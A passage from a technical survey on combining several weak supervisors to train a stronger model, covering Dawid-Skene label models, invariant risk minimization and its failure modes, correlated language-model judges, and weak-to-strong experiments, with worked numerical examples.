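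$$P(Y^1, \dots, Y^m \mid t) = \prod_{e=1}^{m} P(Y^e \mid t).$$

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption. It means that one supervisor's mistake on a positive item doesn't make another's mistake on that item more likely. The labels can still be strongly related, since they all reflect the same truth.

If the developer knew the true labels, estimating the error rates would be a matter of counting. If the developer knew the error rates, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. Dawid and Skene know neither, so they alternate between the two calculations, a procedure called expectation maximization (EM). Let $\mu_i$ be the current probability that item $i$ is positive. The error rates follow from weighted counts,

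$$\alpha_e = \frac{\sum_{i:\,Y_i^e = +1} \mu_i}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad \beta_e = \frac{\sum_{i:\,Y_i^e = -1} (1-\mu_i)}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)},$$

and $\pi$ is the average of the $\mu_i$. Bayes' rule then updates each item:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\pi \prod_e P(Y_i^e \mid t=+1)}{\pi \prod_e P(Y_i^e \mid t=+1) + (1-\pi)\prod_e P(Y_i^e \mid t=-1)}.$$

Each round raises the likelihood of the observed labels or leaves it unchanged. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", although it can stop at a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting point. After the final round, the developer can train the student on the probabilities $\mu_i$ instead of the raw labels.

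### One round by hand

Suppose three supervisors label 20 items. The table shows ten of them. The other ten repeat these with every yes and no swapped, so $\pi$ stays at one half, each supervisor's $\alpha_e$ equals its $\beta_e$, and we can do the arithmetic on the ten items shown.

| Labels from supervisors 1, 2, 3 | Items | P(yes), majority vote | P(yes), after one round | P(yes), at convergence |
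|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

We start by taking the majority vote as the truth. Supervisor 1 agrees with it on 9 of the 10 items and the other two on 8 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8.

In the last row, the three labels have probability $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.036$ if the true answer is yes and $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.064$ if it is no. By Bayes' rule, the probability of yes is therefore $0.036/(0.036 + 0.064) = 0.36$. Repeating this calculation for the other rows completes the round.

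The next round starts by counting again with these probabilities, which gives supervisor 1 an accuracy of 0.89 and the others 0.76. In the fourth round, the last item's probability of yes rises above one half. The accuracies settle at 0.95, 0.72 and 0.72, and supervisor 1 then outvotes the other two.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) show in *Learning From Crowds* that the result is a weighted vote on the log-odds scale. In this example, a label from a supervisor with accuracy $\alpha$ shifts the log-odds by $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. After one round, supervisor 1's vote has weight 2.2 and the other two have weight 1.4 each, so the pair outvotes supervisor 1. At convergence, the weights are 2.9 for supervisor 1 and 0.96 for each of the others, so supervisor 1 wins.

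### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

Li and Cai show that unlabeled data does not determine the best weights. With the independence assumption, however, the supervisors' labels alone are enough to distinguish a good supervisor from a poor one. The assumption generally rules out the alternative truths in Li and Cai's argument, because those usually make the supervisors' errors depend on one another.

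For labels coded $+1$ and $-1$, let $\rho_e = \alpha_e + \beta_e - 1$ measure supervisor $e$'s skill, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for perfection. Independence gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y^e, Y^{e'}) = \rho_e\, \rho_{e'}\, \mathrm{Var}(t).$$

In the table, $\mathrm{Var}(t) = 1$ and each covariance is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. Supervisor 1 agrees with each of the others on 70% of items, so those covariances are 0.4. The other two agree with each other on 60%, so their covariance is 0.2. Then $\rho_1^2 = 0.4 \times 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8$, so $\rho_1 = 0.89$ and supervisor 1's accuracy is 0.95. This matches the result of the EM rounds.

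Two supervisors give one equation for two unknown skills, so the method needs a third supervisor or some outside information. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to just two language-model classifiers and sets the starting values from 400 human labels. The equations also hold if every $\rho_e$ changes sign, so the developer must assume that the supervisors are better than chance overall.

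Dawid and Skene's paper contains no proof that the estimates would be right. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), later researchers recast the problem as decomposing a tensor (an array with more than two dimensions) and proved that it has a unique solution under suitable conditions.

### One network for the truth and one output layer per supervisor

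Dawid and Skene's model does not use the items' features. Raykar and colleagues replace the single probability $\pi$ with a classifier that predicts the true label from those features, and estimate the classifier and the error rates together. The features then help determine an item's label when supervisors disagree.

They tested this on 2,115 regions of mammograms with biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists, two experts and three novices. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for chance. Their classifier reached 0.913, compared with 0.882 for one trained on majority votes and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsy results. The simulation favors their method because it generated labels from the same error model that the method assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, their classifier reached 0.879, compared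 with 0.828 for majority votes and 0.909 for biopsy results.

A neural version has the same structure. A shared network outputs a vector $p(x)$ of true-class probabilities, and an output layer for each supervisor $e$ multiplies it by that supervisor's confusion matrix $A_e$. The product $A_e\,p(x)$ predicts the supervisor's label. After training, the developer keeps only the shared network. In IRM's terms, $p(x)$ corresponds to the representation, and each supervisor has its own final predictor, whereas IRM requires all environments to share one.

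This freedom creates a problem. Take a supervisor who is right on 80% of items in each of two classes. The network could predict the truth and leave the layer to add 20% error. Or the network could output probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with a layer that changes nothing, as if the supervisor were perfect. Both fit the labels equally well. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, choose between such solutions by adding a penalty on the trace of each estimated confusion matrix $\hat A_e$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries:

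$$\sum_{i,e} \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat A_e\, p(x_i),\, Y_i^e\big) + \lambda \sum_e \mathrm{tr}(\hat A_e),$$

where CE is cross-entropy. The diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label, so the penalty favors the explanation in which the supervisors are least reliable. In the example, the traces are 1.6 and 2, and the penalty selects the network that predicts the truth.

Their proof is short. Let $P$ be the confusion matrix of the network's own predictions. If the model fits the labels, the true matrix is $A = \hat A P$. Suppose each diagonal entry of $\hat A$ is the largest in its row, meaning that true members of a class get that class's label more often than members of any other class do. Then

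$$A_{ii} = \sum_j \hat A_{ij} P_{ji} \le \hat A_{ii} \sum_j P_{ji} = \hat A_{ii},$$

so no estimated matrix of this kind can have a smaller trace than the true one. Equality requires $P$ to be the identity, in which case the network predicts the truth. With several supervisors, only the average of their matrices must satisfy the condition, so one hostile supervisor need not spoil the result. The proof assumes that the model fits the labels exactly and that a supervisor's errors depend only on the true class, not on other features of the image.

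In the main experiment, four simulated annotators labeled CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One guessed at random part of the time, two confused particular classes, and one was adversarial. On average, 45% of their labels were correct.

| Method | Four labels per image | One label per image |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices with trace penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| Separate matrices, no penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
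| Generalized EM, as in Raykar and colleagues | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| One matrix for all annotators | 68.8% | 59.9% |
| No error model | 52.3% | 36.0% |

Most of the gain comes from giving each annotator a separate matrix. The trace penalty adds only about a percentage point of accuracy, although it roughly halves the error in the estimated matrices when every image has four labels. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped steeply once the average matrix no longer satisfied the diagonal condition, as the theorem suggests. On real ultrasound images of the heart, the estimated skills separated the sonographers from two non-experts, and the method again outperformed an EM-based alternative.

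### When the errors are not independent

Differences in item difficulty are enough to violate independence. Raykar and colleagues concede this in a footnote, giving the example of an advanced cancer that almost every radiologist labels correctly. Many radiologists also miss the same hard cases. Later models therefore add a term for the item. GLAD gives a correct label the probability $1/(1+e^{-ab})$, where $a$ is the annotator's ability and $b$ is the item's easiness. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends both GLAD and Dawid and Skene's model for language-model annotators. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds effects for how well an item separates good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to guess.

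Supervisors that copy each other cause more damage. Suppose half the items are positive, supervisor 1 is right 90% of the time, and supervisors 2 and 3 are two copies of one model that is right 70% of the time. Supervisor 1's covariance with each copy is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, and the copies' covariance with each other is 1. The formula gives $\rho_1 = 0.32$ and a skill of 1 for each copy. The label model therefore estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and supervisor 1 is 66% accurate, and its labels are right 70% of the time.

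Repeated answers from one model raise the same problem. *BayesPath* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to an AI system that classifies a pathology slide from several views. Because the system's votes on a slide are not separate pieces of evidence, *BayesPath* raises each vote's probability to the power $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of votes, so that together they count as one observation. On slides from many organs, the estimated confusion matrix captured the system's main mistakes, such as reading heart tissue as muscle. The correction works if the developer knows which votes to group. Two models with different names may also have learned the same mistakes, with nothing to indicate that their votes should be grouped.

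Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, address this case for language models that judge other models' answers. They assume that the judges' scores depend on the true quality and on confounders, hidden factors such as wordiness that affect several judges at once. CARE has two versions:

- CARE-SVD, for numerical scores, takes the inverse covariance matrix of the scores and splits it into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, for hidden factors that affect many judges. The directions of the low-rank part are the candidate factors. The guarantee requires the factors to be independent, to have different strengths, and to affect the judges in orthogonal patterns.
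- CARE-Tensor, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that are independent given both quality and the confounder. It then uses three-way averages across the groups, much as Dawid and Skene's model uses three supervisors.

Zhao and colleagues tested these methods against human labels, using 11 to 20 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. Dawid and Skene's model beat majority vote on three of the six classification and preference datasets and lost on the other three. Its worst results were on two preference datasets, PKU-BETTER and PKU-SAFER, where it was right about 55% of the time and majority vote was right about 70% of the time. Correlated judges are a plausible cause, since they can raise each other's estimated accuracy, as the two copies did. CARE-Tensor beat both methods on all six datasets, reaching 78% on PKU-BETTER and 73% on PKU-SAFER. They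 evaluated the combined labels but did not train a student on them.

CARE still has to identify which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE-SVD assumes it is the one that causes the most shared variation across judges, and CARE-Tensor uses the same direction to determine which hidden states count as good. In Example A, length affects both supervisors' scores more than the truth does, so this rule would mostly pick out length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the default may fail.

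Weak-to-strong training with several supervisors does not always use a label model. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train a model to grade individual steps of biological reasoning. They collect labels from a language-model judge under three prompts and from trial completions that test whether a step leads to the right answer. They take a majority vote and use the level of agreement as a sign of reliability. Every source receives the correct final answer, so a flawed step that happens to lead to that answer could pass all of them.

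### Equal averages versus independent errors

For IRM to retain only the truth, all supervisors must give the same average label at each value of the truth. Dawid and Skene's model lets these averages differ but requires the supervisors' errors to be independent given the truth, and neither condition implies the other.

| Supervisors | Equal averages given the truth? | Independent errors given the truth? | Result |
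|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes on yes-or-no labels, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% | No | Yes | The label model recovers the error rates; IRM discards the truth |
| Equal accuracy, with each misled by a different, unrelated feature | Yes | Yes | The label model recovers the error rates; IRM may prefer the truth plus a count of the misleading features |
| Scores that follow the truth equally but reward length unequally (Example A) | Yes | No | IRM removes length; a label model may take length for the truth |
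| Different skill and a common weakness for length (Example C, with its third supervisor) | No | No | IRM returns zero; the label model's estimates are slightly off |
| The same wrong impression in every supervisor | Yes | No | Both return the impression |

Example C violates independence only mildly. The covariances are 0.56, 0.4 and 0.3, so the label model would estimate the three accuracies at 93%, 82% and 73%, instead of the true 90%, 80% and 75%. A flexible student trained on the resulting probabilities still gets every item right. ERM does too, so the label model beats only IRM here.

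IRM has the advantage in Example A only because both supervisors track the truth equally well. The label model is more realistic in allowing supervisors to differ in skill, but language models trained on similar text are likely to violate its independence assumption.

For numerical scores, Li and Cai write supervisor $e$'s score as $g_e = a_e t + \varepsilon_e$, where $t$ is the truth, $a_e$ is the supervisor's sensitivity to it, and $\varepsilon_e$ is the error. Their label-model condition requires each $\varepsilon_e$ to be orthogonal to what the student learns from every other supervisor. With three or more supervisors, the labels then determine everything needed to choose the weights except one common scale, because doubling $t$ and halving every $a_e$ leaves the scores unchanged. Clean labels can supply the scale, and the number needed does not grow with the number of supervisors. The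 condition is not guaranteed by ordinary independence of the supervisors' errors and cannot be verified from unlabeled data.

With four or more supervisors, we can partly check whether their errors are independent. Three binary supervisors produce eight patterns of labels, whose frequencies have seven degrees of freedom. The model also has seven parameters, so it can often fit the data perfectly even when it is wrong. With four supervisors there are 15 degrees of freedom and only nine parameters, so a poor fit would reveal that the errors are related.

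The check cannot detect an error that every supervisor shares. Suppose half the items are positive and every supervisor forms the same impression $s$ of each item. The impression is right on 80% of positive items and 80% of negative ones, and each supervisor reports it incorrectly on 10% of items, independently of the others. The labels are then independent given $s$, so the label model fits perfectly with $s$ in place of the truth. It estimates each supervisor's accuracy as 90%, when the actual figure is 74%. IRM also selects $s$, which is invariant and fits the labels better than the truth does.

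Even adding an infallible supervisor would not help. It agrees with $s$ on 80% of items, so the label model gives it the lowest estimated accuracy. Scalar IRM returns about $0.61s + 0.24t$, which always has the sign of $s$. A small set of clean labels would reveal the problem, because out of 50 the infallible supervisor would match all of them and each of the others would match about 37.

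## Controlled experiments on invariance methods and label noise

Researchers have tested IRM and related methods mostly on constructed data, where they know which feature is reliable and can measure how much the trained model depends on it. The experiments below date from 2019 to 2024, and many use small networks trained from scratch rather than large pretrained students. None gives each environment its own labeler, although some would need only a small change to do so.

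### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues build this task from handwritten digits. They give the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flip 25% of the labels at random. Finally, they color each image red or green to match its label, but use the wrong color for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Color therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but matches it for only 10% of test images.

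| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM learned to predict labels from color. It probably also memorized some individual images, because the best rule based on digit and color matches only 85% of the training labels. IRM's accuracy was within about 6 percentage points of that of a model trained without color.

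This is IRM's best-known success, but the labels are equally noisy in every environment.

The comparison also favored IRM. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment tried random training settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment, while ERM's settings were arbitrary. When they trained 100 networks per method with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had much lower test losses than ERM. But the IRMv1 network with the best training objective did notably worse at test than a model that always outputs zero. A developer with weak supervisors has no correctly labeled test environment for choosing $\lambda$.

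A less famous experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues is closer to the case of raters who differ in carelessness. The label is a number. Ten input features cause it, and ten others are effects of it. In half of the eight set-ups, the variance of the label noise ranges from 0.04 in one training environment to 25 in another. IRM estimated the features' weights more accurately than ERM in all eight set-ups, usually by orders of magnitude, so it can work with very unequal noise as long as the average label stays the same. However, ERM was less accurate because it used the effects of the label, and a rater's score has no effect on the answer being rated. If raters differ only in random noise around the true score, there is no error feature for IRM to remove, and ERM also learns the true score given enough data.

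### Colored MNIST with fixed images and two labelers

To test supervisors, an experimenter would have to reverse the order of construction, fixing the colored images first and drawing the labels afterward. The experimenter could pool the images from both training environments and have two artificial labelers label all of them. For each combination of digit and color, labeler 1 would assign each label as often as it occurs in the first environment, and labeler 2 as often as it occurs in the second. The true label would then be the digit's class before any flipping.

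| | Correct when color matches digit class (67.5% of images) | Correct when it does not (32.5%) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 92% | 43% | 76% |
| Labeler 2 | 96% | 25% | 73% |

If $D = \pm 1$ is the digit's class and $C = \pm 1$ is the color, the labelers' average labels are about $0.35D + 0.49C$ and $0.21D + 0.71C$.

The digit is no longer an invariant feature. In the original task, color matches the digit's class in 65% of the images in one environment and 70% in the other, and this exactly offsets the stronger link between color and label. Fixing the images removes this offset, so the labelers differ in accuracy and in their average label for a given digit. The only groupings of images that pass the invariance test have an average label of zero in every group, so exact IRM returns zero.

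Scalar IRM does better, returning about $0.54D + 0.19C$ by the earlier formula for the shortest combination. The sign of this output is right on every image. ERM returns the average, $0.28D + 0.60C$, whose sign follows the color and is right on 67.5% of images. These figures assume squared error, unlimited data and an infinite penalty weight. Scalar IRM would therefore beat ERM even though the principle it approximates would fail. It succeeds because the labelers differ more in their use of color than in their use of the digit. If they differed more in their use of the digit, the sign of scalar IRM's output would follow the color instead.

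### Why the derivative test accepts a predictor that uses color

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to the two bits $D$ and $C$ and calculate the solutions exactly. The failure of scalar IRM mentioned earlier occurs when they flip only 10% of the labels and make 20% and 25% of the colors wrong in the two training environments, which makes the digit the stronger signal. In the test environment, 90% of the colors are wrong. The table gives each predictor's output in the direction of the digit and its loss, which is half the squared error.

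| Predictor | Output when color agrees with digit | Output when it disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Based on the printed outputs, ERM's test loss should apparently be 0.30, but this doesn't change the ranking.) All three predictors' outputs have the same sign as the digit on every input. They differ in how much color changes their confidence, and scalar IRM uses color more than ERM does.

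A calculation that Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, sent to Kamath and colleagues explains where this solution comes from. Write the predictor as $f = pD + qC$, and let $B_e$ be the average of $CY$ in environment $e$, which is 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The average of $DY$ is 0.8 in both. The derivative test requires $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$, which becomes

$$p^2 + q^2 + 1.6\,pq\,B_e = 0.8\,p + B_e\,q.$$

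Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $1.6\,pq = q$, so either $q = 0$ or $p = 0.625$. Setting $q = 0$ removes color and gives either the full IRM solution or the zero predictor. Substituting $p = 0.625$ back gives $q = \pm 0.33$, and the positive value gives the scalar IRM predictor in the table. Scalar IRM selects this predictor because it has a lower training loss than the one that ignores color.

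The derivative test checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would reduce the loss. In the first training environment, the scalar IRM predictor is overconfident by 0.01 when digit and color agree and underconfident by 0.09 when they disagree. Agreement is more common and the outputs are larger in that case, so the two errors cancel in the derivative. In the second environment, the errors are 0.03 and 0.21, and they cancel again. Full IRM would check the two cases separately and detect that, in each case, the average label differs between environments.

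Adding environments does not remove the extra solutions, because they satisfy the test for every possible link between color and label. They exist only when fewer than about 14.6% of labels are flipped (or, by symmetry, more than about 85.4%), so they do not occur in the original task, where 25% are flipped. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on colored digits with 10% of labels flipped, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM and performed about as well.

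This failure would not occur with supervisors who label the same inputs. The product $pq$ appears in the subtraction because digit and color agree more often in one environment than in the other. When the inputs are the same, digit and color agree at the same rate for both supervisors, so the product cancels. If both supervisors also track the digit equally well, the equation reduces to $q = 0$. IRMv1's failure in the four-answer table had a different cause, too few supervisors.

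Huh and Baidya tested how the starting point of training affects IRMv1's result, using a small regression task with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments whose inputs differ. From most starting points, IRMv1 did not reach the correct predictor. Their own constraint, which requires the average of $fY$ to be equal across environments, is linear and leaves a single minimum. Training with it reached the correct predictor from every starting point. When the environments have common inputs, this constraint leads to the same solution as scalar IRM, so a developer who wants that solution would do better with the linear constraint.

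### Slightly unequal flip rates

Another calculation by Kamath and colleagues is more directly relevant to supervisors. They start with three two-bit environments in which 25% of the labels are flipped and 10%, 20% and 30% of the colors, respectively, are wrong. Scalar IRM learns to predict from the digit. They then change the label flip rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and change the color error rates by similar amounts. Scalar IRM now sets both weights to zero, because three slightly inconsistent equations in two weights generally share only the zero solution.

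The small changes were meant to imitate sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. IRMv1 was less sensitive to these changes than scalar IRM. At moderate values of $\lambda$ the changes made little difference, but beyond a certain value the predictor dropped abruptly to zero.

Weak supervisors with error rates of 24.5% and 25.5% would create the same inconsistency, but more data would not remove it because the error rates actually differ. The developer would need a $\lambda$ large enough to suppress the error features but small enough not to suppress the truth. If the supervisors were 90% and 70% accurate, the range of suitable values could be narrow or empty.

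### Noise that differs between environments

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, study environments with different amounts of noise. Their noise is in the inputs, as when snow hides part of a dog in a photograph, and the labels keep the same flip rate everywhere. Their method, ICorr, penalizes differences between environments in

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X^e) - \mathbb{E}f(X^e))\,Y^e\big],$$

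the covariance of the prediction with the label. Input noise that is independent of the label leaves this covariance unchanged for a linear predictor, although it changes the training loss and the IRMv1 derivative.

The first experiment adds Gaussian noise to both bits of the two-bit task with 10% flips. The noise has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in one training environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the other. With an infinite penalty weight, IRMv1 and VREx, which penalizes the variance of the training loss across environments, both return zero and have a loss of 0.50. ICorr's test loss is 0.18, the same as the best invariant predictor's, and ERM's is 0.30.

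On Colored MNIST, Jin and colleagues leave the first training environment clean and add noise to the images in the second. The table gives the average accuracy on clean test images over 100 runs, counting only runs whose test accuracy was below their training accuracy.

| Method | No noise | Noise variance 0.5 | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
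| VREx | 69.0% | 43.2% | 33.0% |
| ICorr | 68.3% | 53.7% | 44.2% |

Noise in just one environment removed nearly all of IRMv1's advantage over ERM. ICorr did best, but its average accuracy was close to or below the 50% expected from guessing. At a noise variance of 0.5, its runs ranged from 26.7% to 69.4%.

The differences were smaller on two image benchmarks with added noise, PACS and VLCS. Averaged over the four test domains of PACS, ERM reached 87.0%, IRMv1 85.7% and ICorr about 89%. On VLCS, the figures were 78.0%, 78.4% and about 80%. Jin and colleagues used validation data from the test domain to choose which version of each trained model to score, but a developer facing a new domain would not have that data.

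This design would become a test of weak supervision if the labelers saw the noisy images and the student saw the clean ones. Each supervisor's accuracy would then depend on how degraded its images were, much as a human rater's accuracy might suffer from skimming.

ICorr would not solve the resulting problem. Suppose all the supervisors label the same inputs with $+1$ or $-1$ and say yes equally often. The squared error on supervisor $e$'s labels is

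$$\mathbb{E}[(f - Y^e)^2] = \mathbb{E}[f^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,Y^e] + 1,$$

and only the middle term varies between supervisors. Equal losses (VREx), equal covariances (ICorr) and Huh and Baidya's constraint therefore all require the same thing, that the prediction be uncorrelated with the supervisors' disagreements. In the limit of a large penalty, all three select the predictor that scalar IRM selects, which is zero for the earlier pair of supervisors with accuracies of 90% and 70%.

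ICorr and IRMv1 both tolerate numerical scores with the same average but different scatter, so ICorr has no advantage on such scores when the environments share the same inputs.

### Label noise at the same rate everywhere

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, flip labels at random with the same probability $\eta$ across the whole dataset, and use memorization to explain why this makes ERM depend more on spurious features. A model with far more parameters than examples can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, by using irrelevant details of each input. It can learn the true rule and memorize the flipped labels, or learn a spurious rule and memorize that rule's exceptions as well.

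Let the spurious feature match the correct label in a fraction $\gamma$ of $n$ examples. The true rule leaves $\eta n$ examples to memorize. The spurious rule is wrong about a label if the feature is wrong and the label is not flipped, or if the feature is right and the label is flipped. The number of additional examples it leaves to memorize is

$$n\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta\big] - \eta n = n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

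With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.9$, the spurious rule requires memorizing 100 more examples than the true rule when there is no label noise, 50 more at 25% noise, and 20 more at 40%. Gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorized example adds to them. Qiao and Low's theorem states that if the squared size of the weights needed for the true rule exceeds that for the spurious rule by at least $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ times the average increase from memorizing one example, then with high probability the spurious solution has smaller weights overall, including the weights used for memorization. This condition is easier to meet with more label noise and harder to meet with more data.

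Their simulations were consistent with this. As label noise increased, errors rose much more on the minority of examples where the spurious feature was wrong than on the majority. IRM, VREx and GroupDRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss, were more robust to label noise than ERM in some synthetic tests with substantial noise and a strong spurious correlation. On real datasets with added label noise, however, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that these methods generally outperform ERM. They suggest that ERM's failure may be less pronounced in practice than in constructed examples. This may also apply to weak-to-strong training, because the pretrained student may already represent the truth well enough to make it less likely to learn the spurious rule.

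This design would represent supervisors only if the flip probability varied by labeler. If all labelers share a single rate, the truth remains invariant, which is the case most favorable to IRM.

Having several supervisors label the same items would also weaken the mechanism that harms ERM. If two supervisors each flip 25% of labels independently, they disagree on 37.5% of items, and no student that sees only the input can fit both labels. Both labels are wrong on only 6.25% of items, so the student has far fewer consistent mistakes to memorize. This benefit comes from collecting two labels per item and requires no invariance penalty.

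### Groups inferred from rewards

In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) apply an invariance constraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Zheng and colleagues apply the constraint to the language model and leave the reward model's training unchanged.

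They have no predefined environments, so they infer two groups during training. The usual algorithm, PPO, already includes a critic, a network that estimates how much reward a response will earn. They add a classifier to the critic's final layer that assigns each response a probability of belonging to each group, and train it to make the groups' average returns as different as possible. The language model is trained against this classifier, with the objective

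$$\max_\theta \; \text{expected return} - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two groups' average returns. The two steps alternate. In their illustration, one group contains easy data on which reward rises quickly but fluctuates, and the other contains difficult data on which it rises slowly and steadily.

Zheng and colleagues report that their method is more stable and generalizes better than ordinary PPO on general assistant and summarization tasks. The method also lets the language model move further from its starting point for some groups than for others, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the variance term.

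These groups are unrelated to who gave the labels. The same reward model scores both groups, so any bias it learned from the raters affects both. If it scores long answers higher, the language model can equalize the groups' returns by writing long answers in each. The constraint is also on average reward, whereas IRM's is on the average label given the features.

Using raters as environments would require moving the constraint to the reward model and recording who made each choice. The reward model's usual loss assumes that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

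$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. Suppose one answer in every pair is better by the same amount, and two raters identify it 90% and 70% of the time. The reward gap that best fits the first rater is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and the gap that best fits the second is $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. Scalar IRM needs one gap that neither rater's data would rescale, and the only such gap is zero. ERM would settle on a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ if the raters judged equally many pairs, and would rank every pair correctly.

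## Controlled experiments with weak supervisors and strong students

Unlike the tests of invariance methods, weak-to-strong experiments use pretrained students that learn from real weak supervisors. None of the experiments below applies an invariance penalty, but they bear on two assumptions behind the proposal. The first is that students absorb some kinds of error more than others, which gives a penalty something to correct. The second is that several supervisors provide more information than one.

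### Predictable and random errors

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error structure while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. In the simplest version, they trained linear classifiers on one language model's internal features for SciQ, a set of science exam questions. A supervisor that saw only some of the features labeled 13,000 questions, and a student that saw all the features learned from those labels. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it nearly did. It was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct.

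They then randomly flipped some of the correct labels to give the same error rate, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 features. The student ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

A further experiment used finetuned language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues flipped as many correct labels as a real weak model got wrong, but chose them in different ways:

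- random examples;
- the examples with the longest prompts, or those with the shortest;
- the examples on which the ceiling model, trained on correct labels, was least confident;
- the examples that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence, an adversarial choice.

The PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to fit the supervisor's errors. Students overfit much faster when the errors fell on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

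In the most extreme test, they added the weak model's answer to every prompt, so the student could match its labels from that answer alone. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. A confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels, gave a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks but only 0.046 here.

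Random errors average out given enough data, so an invariance penalty would need to remove only the predictable ones. The synthetic labels would be a good test of whether it can do so, because the labelers share their inputs and have equal error rates.

A calculation suggests that scalar IRM would avoid errors that ERM makes in such a test. Suppose that half the items are positive and that length is unrelated to the truth $T = \pm 1$. Labeler 1 mislabels the longest quarter of the items and labeler 2 mislabels a random quarter, so labeler 2's average label is $0.5T$ on every item. ERM learns the average of the two labelers, which is $0.75T$ on most items but $-0.25T$ on the longest quarter, where it gets every item wrong. The earlier formula for scalar IRM puts all the weight on labeler 2 and gives $0.5T$, which has the right sign everywhere.

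The penalty gains nothing if labeler 2 mislabels the shortest quarter instead. Scalar IRM then weights the labelers equally, as ERM does, and returns $T$ on the middle half of the items and zero on the rest. The same happens with any two labelers whose answers depend only on the input. Their labels are always $+1$ or $-1$, so $\|g_e\|^2 = 1$, and unless they agree on everything the formula gives

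$$w_2 = \frac{1 - \langle g_1, g_2\rangle}{2 - 2\langle g_1, g_2\rangle} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A weak model that always outputs its most likely answer is this kind of labeler, so scalar IRM is the same as plain averaging when there are two such models and the student is flexible enough to reproduce both.

### A single teacher and unbalanced groups

A student can also pick up a spurious feature because some kinds of example are rare in the training data. Liu and colleagues model a teacher that learns from a small labeled set in which a share $\eta_\ell$ of examples come from a minority group, such as cows on beaches. The teacher labels a second, large set whose minority share is $\eta_u$, and the student learns from these labels. The same true rule applies to both groups and both models can express it, so the teacher's errors come only from noise in its limited data.

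Suppose that the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and that the student's training set is very large. On a test set with minority share $\eta_t$, the errors are then proportional to

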